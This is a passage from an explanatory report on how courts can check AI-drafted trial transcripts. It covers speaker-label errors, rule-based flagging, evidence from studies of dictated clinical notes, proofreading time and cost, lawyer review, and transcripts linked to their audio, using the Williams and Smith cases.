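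Prevail, the transcription vendor, gives each remote participant a separate channel. When people share a room, its staff check the speaker labels during the proceeding and resolve doubtful ones. This should catch many errors, but it requires extra staff at every session, which a county court may not be able to afford.

An easier check is for the judge to name the lawyers. A lawyer has to object before the witness answers, which leaves no time for an introduction, but the judge can easily say "Ms. Jones's objection is overruled" instead of "overruled". The lawyer's name then appears in the transcript, where it contradicts a BAILIFF label on the line above. "Mr. Smith, you may begin your closing argument" would likewise identify the speaker of the State's closing. The method fails if the judge forgets or the transcript has the names wrong, as the Williams transcript sometimes did.

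A log of speakers, which Texas requires, would have been most useful for the closing argument. An entry such as "2:14, State's closing, Smith" contradicts a label that says THE COURT. Objections are harder to log because several may come within a minute. The log helps only if the person who labels the speakers receives it.

### In the draft

Diarization programs score how closely each stretch of speech matches each voice, so a developer can have them flag labels where the top two scores are close. In the fictional exchange described earlier, the objection matched the bailiff's voice at 0.51 and the defence lawyer's at 0.44, so a program set to flag gaps below 0.10 would flag this label for a person to check against the recording.

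But software can also give a wrong label a high confidence score. A check for low scores would miss the prosecutor's motion in that exchange, because the merged stretch matched the judge's voice at 0.95. It would also miss the closing argument, where the only mistake was the name given to the voice.

When time is short, software can help decide what to check. Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2017), in *Transcribing Against Time*, describe a program that selects passages for a person to correct within a fixed time budget. One model estimates the number of errors in each passage and another estimates how long the person will take to correct it. The program then chooses the set of passages *S* that gives the

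maximum of Σ errors(*s*), subject to Σ time(*s*) ≤ *T*,

where the sums run over the passages *s* in *S*, and *T* is the time available. It also updates its time estimates as the person works, so it can adapt to a slow or fast transcriber.

A court checking a trial transcript would need to give extra weight to objections, motions and rulings. If it only counted errors, ten wrong words in a witness's answer on a minor point would take priority over a wrong speaker label on "Objection".

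Rules about roles don't depend on the software's confidence at all. The simplest would query any label that is missing from Indiana's prescribed list. Since the list has no entry for a bailiff, this rule alone would have caught the objection on page 177. A few more would cover most of the absurd errors:

- Only THE COURT says "sustained" or "overruled".
- THE COURT doesn't object or say "the State moves".
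- A lawyer who is questioning a witness doesn't object to the question.
- Each side's closing argument appears under the name of one of its own lawyers.

The second rule would have caught the motion in *Williams* if the wording was at all typical. The last rule would have caught the closing argument if most of it appeared under the judge's name, because the program would have found no long speech by a prosecutor after the evidence ended. The rule about questioning can reveal a swap between opposing lawyers that a reader might miss.

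The rules would raise some false alarms, for example when a defendant without a lawyer gives the closing argument, but dismissing one takes a few seconds. They would miss a swap between two defendants' lawyers, since either could have made the objection.

Random spot checks would do much worse. If a 448-page transcript has three wrong labels on different pages, checking a random tenth of the pages has only about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of finding at least one.

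A chatbot could apply looser versions of these rules, but it should only flag doubtful labels, not change the text. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) tested how well a language model, DeepSeek v2, corrected speech recognition drafts in Chinese. With the basic method, the share of wrong characters rose from 5.06% to 53.10%, mostly because the model added text. When the model had to look for errors first, work in stages and verify its answers, the rate fell to 4.69%, only slightly better than in the uncorrected drafts.

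*Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) reports that language models introduce errors into correct transcripts when they work from the text without the audio. It covers synthetic speech, audiobooks and medical recordings. A chatbot that proofreads a trial transcript without the audio can flag an objection attributed to the bailiff as odd, but it can't determine who objected.

### Proofreading against the audio

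In Lawrence County, the software drafts the transcript of an hour-long hearing in less than 15 minutes. Riedel then corrects the draft while listening to the full recording. She can slow down fast speech or replay an unclear passage. When a lawyer and a witness are talking back and forth, she often finds the draft too hard to clean up, so she deletes that section and types it from scratch.

This habit probably improves the speaker labels too. Such exchanges are hard to diarize because the speaker changes every few seconds. By deleting the section, Riedel removes both the software's words and its guesses about who was talking.

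She and Judge Andrew Ballard estimate that starting from a draft has cut the time she needs for a certified transcript by about half. Their estimate isn't based on a timed comparison, and Court News Ohio doesn't report how many errors remain in her finished transcripts. Ballard is enthusiastic about the software but says the AI transcript "is far from perfect and always requires edits".

The best measurements of how well such editing works come from hospitals. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues studied 217 notes dictated by 144 doctors at two American health care organizations (*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, 2018). Software drafted each note, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared all three versions with a careful transcription of the audio. They called an error clinically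 significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note.

| Version | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Software draft | 7.4 | 63.6% |
| Edited by a transcriptionist | 0.4 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 7.8% |

Editing cut the total number of errors by 94% between the first two versions, from 8,161 to 461, and the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, from 468 to 41. Clinically significant errors were therefore slightly more likely to remain. If a 90,000-word trial transcript had serious errors at the same rate as the edited notes, it would contain about 33 of them. That is only a rough guide, because a doctor dictating alone is easier to transcribe than a courtroom, and a dictated note has no speaker labels to get wrong.

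The true error rates may be somewhat higher. The people who made the careful transcriptions used the transcriptionists' versions for reference, so they could have repeated some of their mistakes. The two trained annotators who marked the errors also overlooked some. In a sample of 33 notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found.

Two checkers don't miss errors independently, since a believable mistake can easily fool both. If they did, and each missed 22% of errors, both would miss only about 5%. In one case, a doctor prescribed oxycodone "PRN for pain", meaning only when needed. The software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it.

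*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, explains that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. An omitted speaker label poses the same problem. If the draft leaves out the prosecutor's name before a motion, the judge seems to still be speaking.

### Why believable errors survive

Most participants in the University of York experiment left a believable error uncorrected, probably because people tend to hear the words they have just read. Harrington's evidence to the House of Lords inquiry *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts* gives another example. A speaker said, "He does a cooki- he does cooking now," and the software wrote, "He does a cookie. He is cooking now." She expects errors like this, which fit both the sound and the grammar, to be the hardest to spot.

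A court reporter's confidence is not much protection against a wrong speaker label. In *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, Fraser and Kinoshita (2021) ran an experiment with unclear recordings of the kind that police transcribe for juries. Listeners could be led to hear suggested words without realizing it, and their confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had heard correctly. So a reporter who feels certain about who made a muffled objection could still be wrong.

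Forensic speech experts try to avoid this by starting with no information about the case and making several drafts. For indistinct audio, the process can take 60 to 100 times the length of the recording, so no court could use it for a whole trial. A court reporter could still check a doubtful label in a similar way by hiding it, listening to the line, writing down who seems to be speaking, and only then looking at the draft.

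It is less clear how much fluent text adds to the problem. *Desirable Unfamiliarity* (2025) tracked the eye movements of 20 people as they dictated using five different displays. While speaking, they spent only 7% to 11% of their time actively reading the text. They preferred a summary written by a language model to the other displays, even though it contained words they hadn't used. This suggests that people are quite willing to accept changes to their own words if the result reads well, but the study didn't measure how many errors they caught.

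Errors in a rough draft are at least easier to notice. Another of Harrington's recordings includes "Touch wood we'll be alright", which the software transcribed as "Touch wood with we alright". Anyone checking that line would replay the audio. If a language model had turned it into a sensible but wrong sentence, the checker would have had less reason to. So people could miss a higher share of the errors when the software makes fewer of them, though nobody seems to have measured this for court transcripts.

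Even less is known about how well people correct speaker labels. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that earlier research on correcting drafts dealt mainly with the words. Harrington (2024), a doctoral thesis, found "a huge research gap" on how to produce transcripts for the criminal justice system, including by combining people and software.

### Is checking quicker than typing?

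Correcting a draft usually takes less time than typing from scratch, but estimates of the saving vary widely. *Automation of Language Sample Analysis* reports that, for a 30-minute research recording, software does in 7 minutes or less what would take a person 8 hours or more, and a person then needs about an hour to correct the result. A court would probably save less, because at least 16 hours of manual work per hour of audio is slower than most estimates for typing.

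At the other extreme, moderators of a voice-message forum in India saved only about 57 seconds by using AI drafts for transcripts that otherwise averaged 339 seconds. In *Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation*, one moderator said they had to keep pausing the audio to replace words, and sometimes found it better to write the transcript themselves. They considered drafts useful if no more than about 10% to 15% of the words were wrong.

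*The effects of automatic speech recognition quality on human transcription latency* (2016) found a higher break-even point. Its participants, recruited online, worked faster from a draft only if the draft's word error rate was under 30%. The paper also warns that transcribers may not realize when a draft is too inaccurate to help. Modern software does far better than that with clear speech, but ElevenLabs had a word error rate of about 30% in the test on meetings with one distant microphone. A court with bad microphones could therefore lose time by using AI.

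Word error rate doesn't fully measure how much work a transcript needs, as *Human–machine collaboration in transcription* also argues. The metric ignores speaker labels, and someone may have to listen to the whole recording to correct them.

Estimates of how long it takes to type a transcript from scratch differ almost as much. The National Court Reporters Association estimates four hours for each hour of audio, while *The AI Act in a law enforcement context* gives 11 to 14 hours for a professional transcribing investigative interviews. At the lower rate, a ten-hour trial like Williams's would take about 40 hours to type. A saving like Lawrence County's would cut that to 20 hours, and at least ten of those would go to playing the recording once at normal speed.

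Indiana's fees in 2011 were $2.50 to $7.50 a page, so 448 pages would have brought in $1,120 to $3,360, or $56 to $168 an hour for 20 hours of work. A proper check can therefore be affordable, but a per-page fee also gives people a financial reason to skip it, because someone who spent only five hours skimming the draft would earn four times as much per hour.

A court reporter without time to proofread everything could at least listen to every objection, motion and ruling, and to the start of each closing argument. Playing 200 such moments at 15 seconds each would take 50 minutes, plus the time to find them. This check would probably have caught all three of the Indiana misattributions, but it would miss a wrong label on a witness's answer or an objection that the software had left out.

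### Review by the lawyers

The trial lawyers have an advantage over any outside transcriber because they know what they said. In the hospital study, doctors reviewed notes they had dictated and professionals had already edited, and cut the number of clinically significant errors from 41 to 21. A defence lawyer who searched the transcript for "objection" could similarly notice that one of their own objections was labelled BAILIFF.

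Having lawyers proofread transcripts is expensive, however, and Scott Greenfield of Simple Justice says many don't bother. The Williams transcript is consistent with that, since its errors were still there when the appeals judges read it. Either neither side's lawyers noticed the errors or nobody thought them worth correcting. Leaving them uncorrected wouldn't necessarily be careless, because an objection wrongly attributed to a bailiff makes no difference if the appeal is about something else.

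The review would work better if the court sent the draft to both trial lawyers before certification, with a list of the lines that the software or the rules had flagged. Each lawyer could then answer a few specific questions while their memory was fairly fresh. The review would work badly if a lawyer had a reason to claim an objection, so any disagreement would still have to be settled from the audio.

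### Linking the transcript to the recording

Speech recognition software already gives each word a start time, so a vendor can produce a transcript that plays the audio when a reader clicks a line. With one, Judge Felix could have checked in a few seconds who objected on page 177, instead of writing "presumably". The audio should start slightly before the line. *Automation of Language Sample Analysis* notes that software occasionally gives the wrong start time to one-word remarks such as "sure" or "yeah", and "objection" is also one word.

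In *United States v. Smith*, the federal case in Michigan, a judge used a recording to identify an error in an AI-generated transcript. Two detectives had interviewed Smith the day after his arrest on child sexual exploitation charges. Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and found that "But I need to have an attorney here" in the transcript should have been "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

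One word changed a statement into a question, which can affect whether a suspect has invoked the right to counsel. Courts generally exclude answers that police obtain by continuing to question a suspect who has clearly asked for a lawyer, but under *Davis v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1994), an ambiguous remark isn't enough. "I need to have an attorney here" can plausibly be read as a request, while someone who asks whether he needs one is seeking advice and may decide to go without.

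Berg ruled in June 2026 that Smith had not unambiguously asked for a lawyer and had knowingly given up his rights. He refused to exclude the interview, according to eDiscovery Today. If Berg had relied on the transcript, Smith would have had a much stronger argument. Patrice thinks the real fault is in the law, for making the right to a lawyer too hard for ordinary people to invoke, but he agrees that the software got the words wrong.

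The government supplied the AI transcript in *Smith* only as an aid to following the audio, not as an official court transcript. Berg therefore had the recording, and he had good reason to play it because Smith's motion depended on what Smith had said in the interview. Appeals judges, by contrast, usually have only the certified transcript, and the recording stays with the trial court unless someone asks for it.

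The recording also helped because the words were clear. If an objection is muffled, a judge who has already read the transcript could hear what it suggests, and Harrington warns that judges are as susceptible to this as anyone else. A link to the audio doesn't prevent that, and it won't catch a wrong label that seems believable enough that nobody thinks to click on it.
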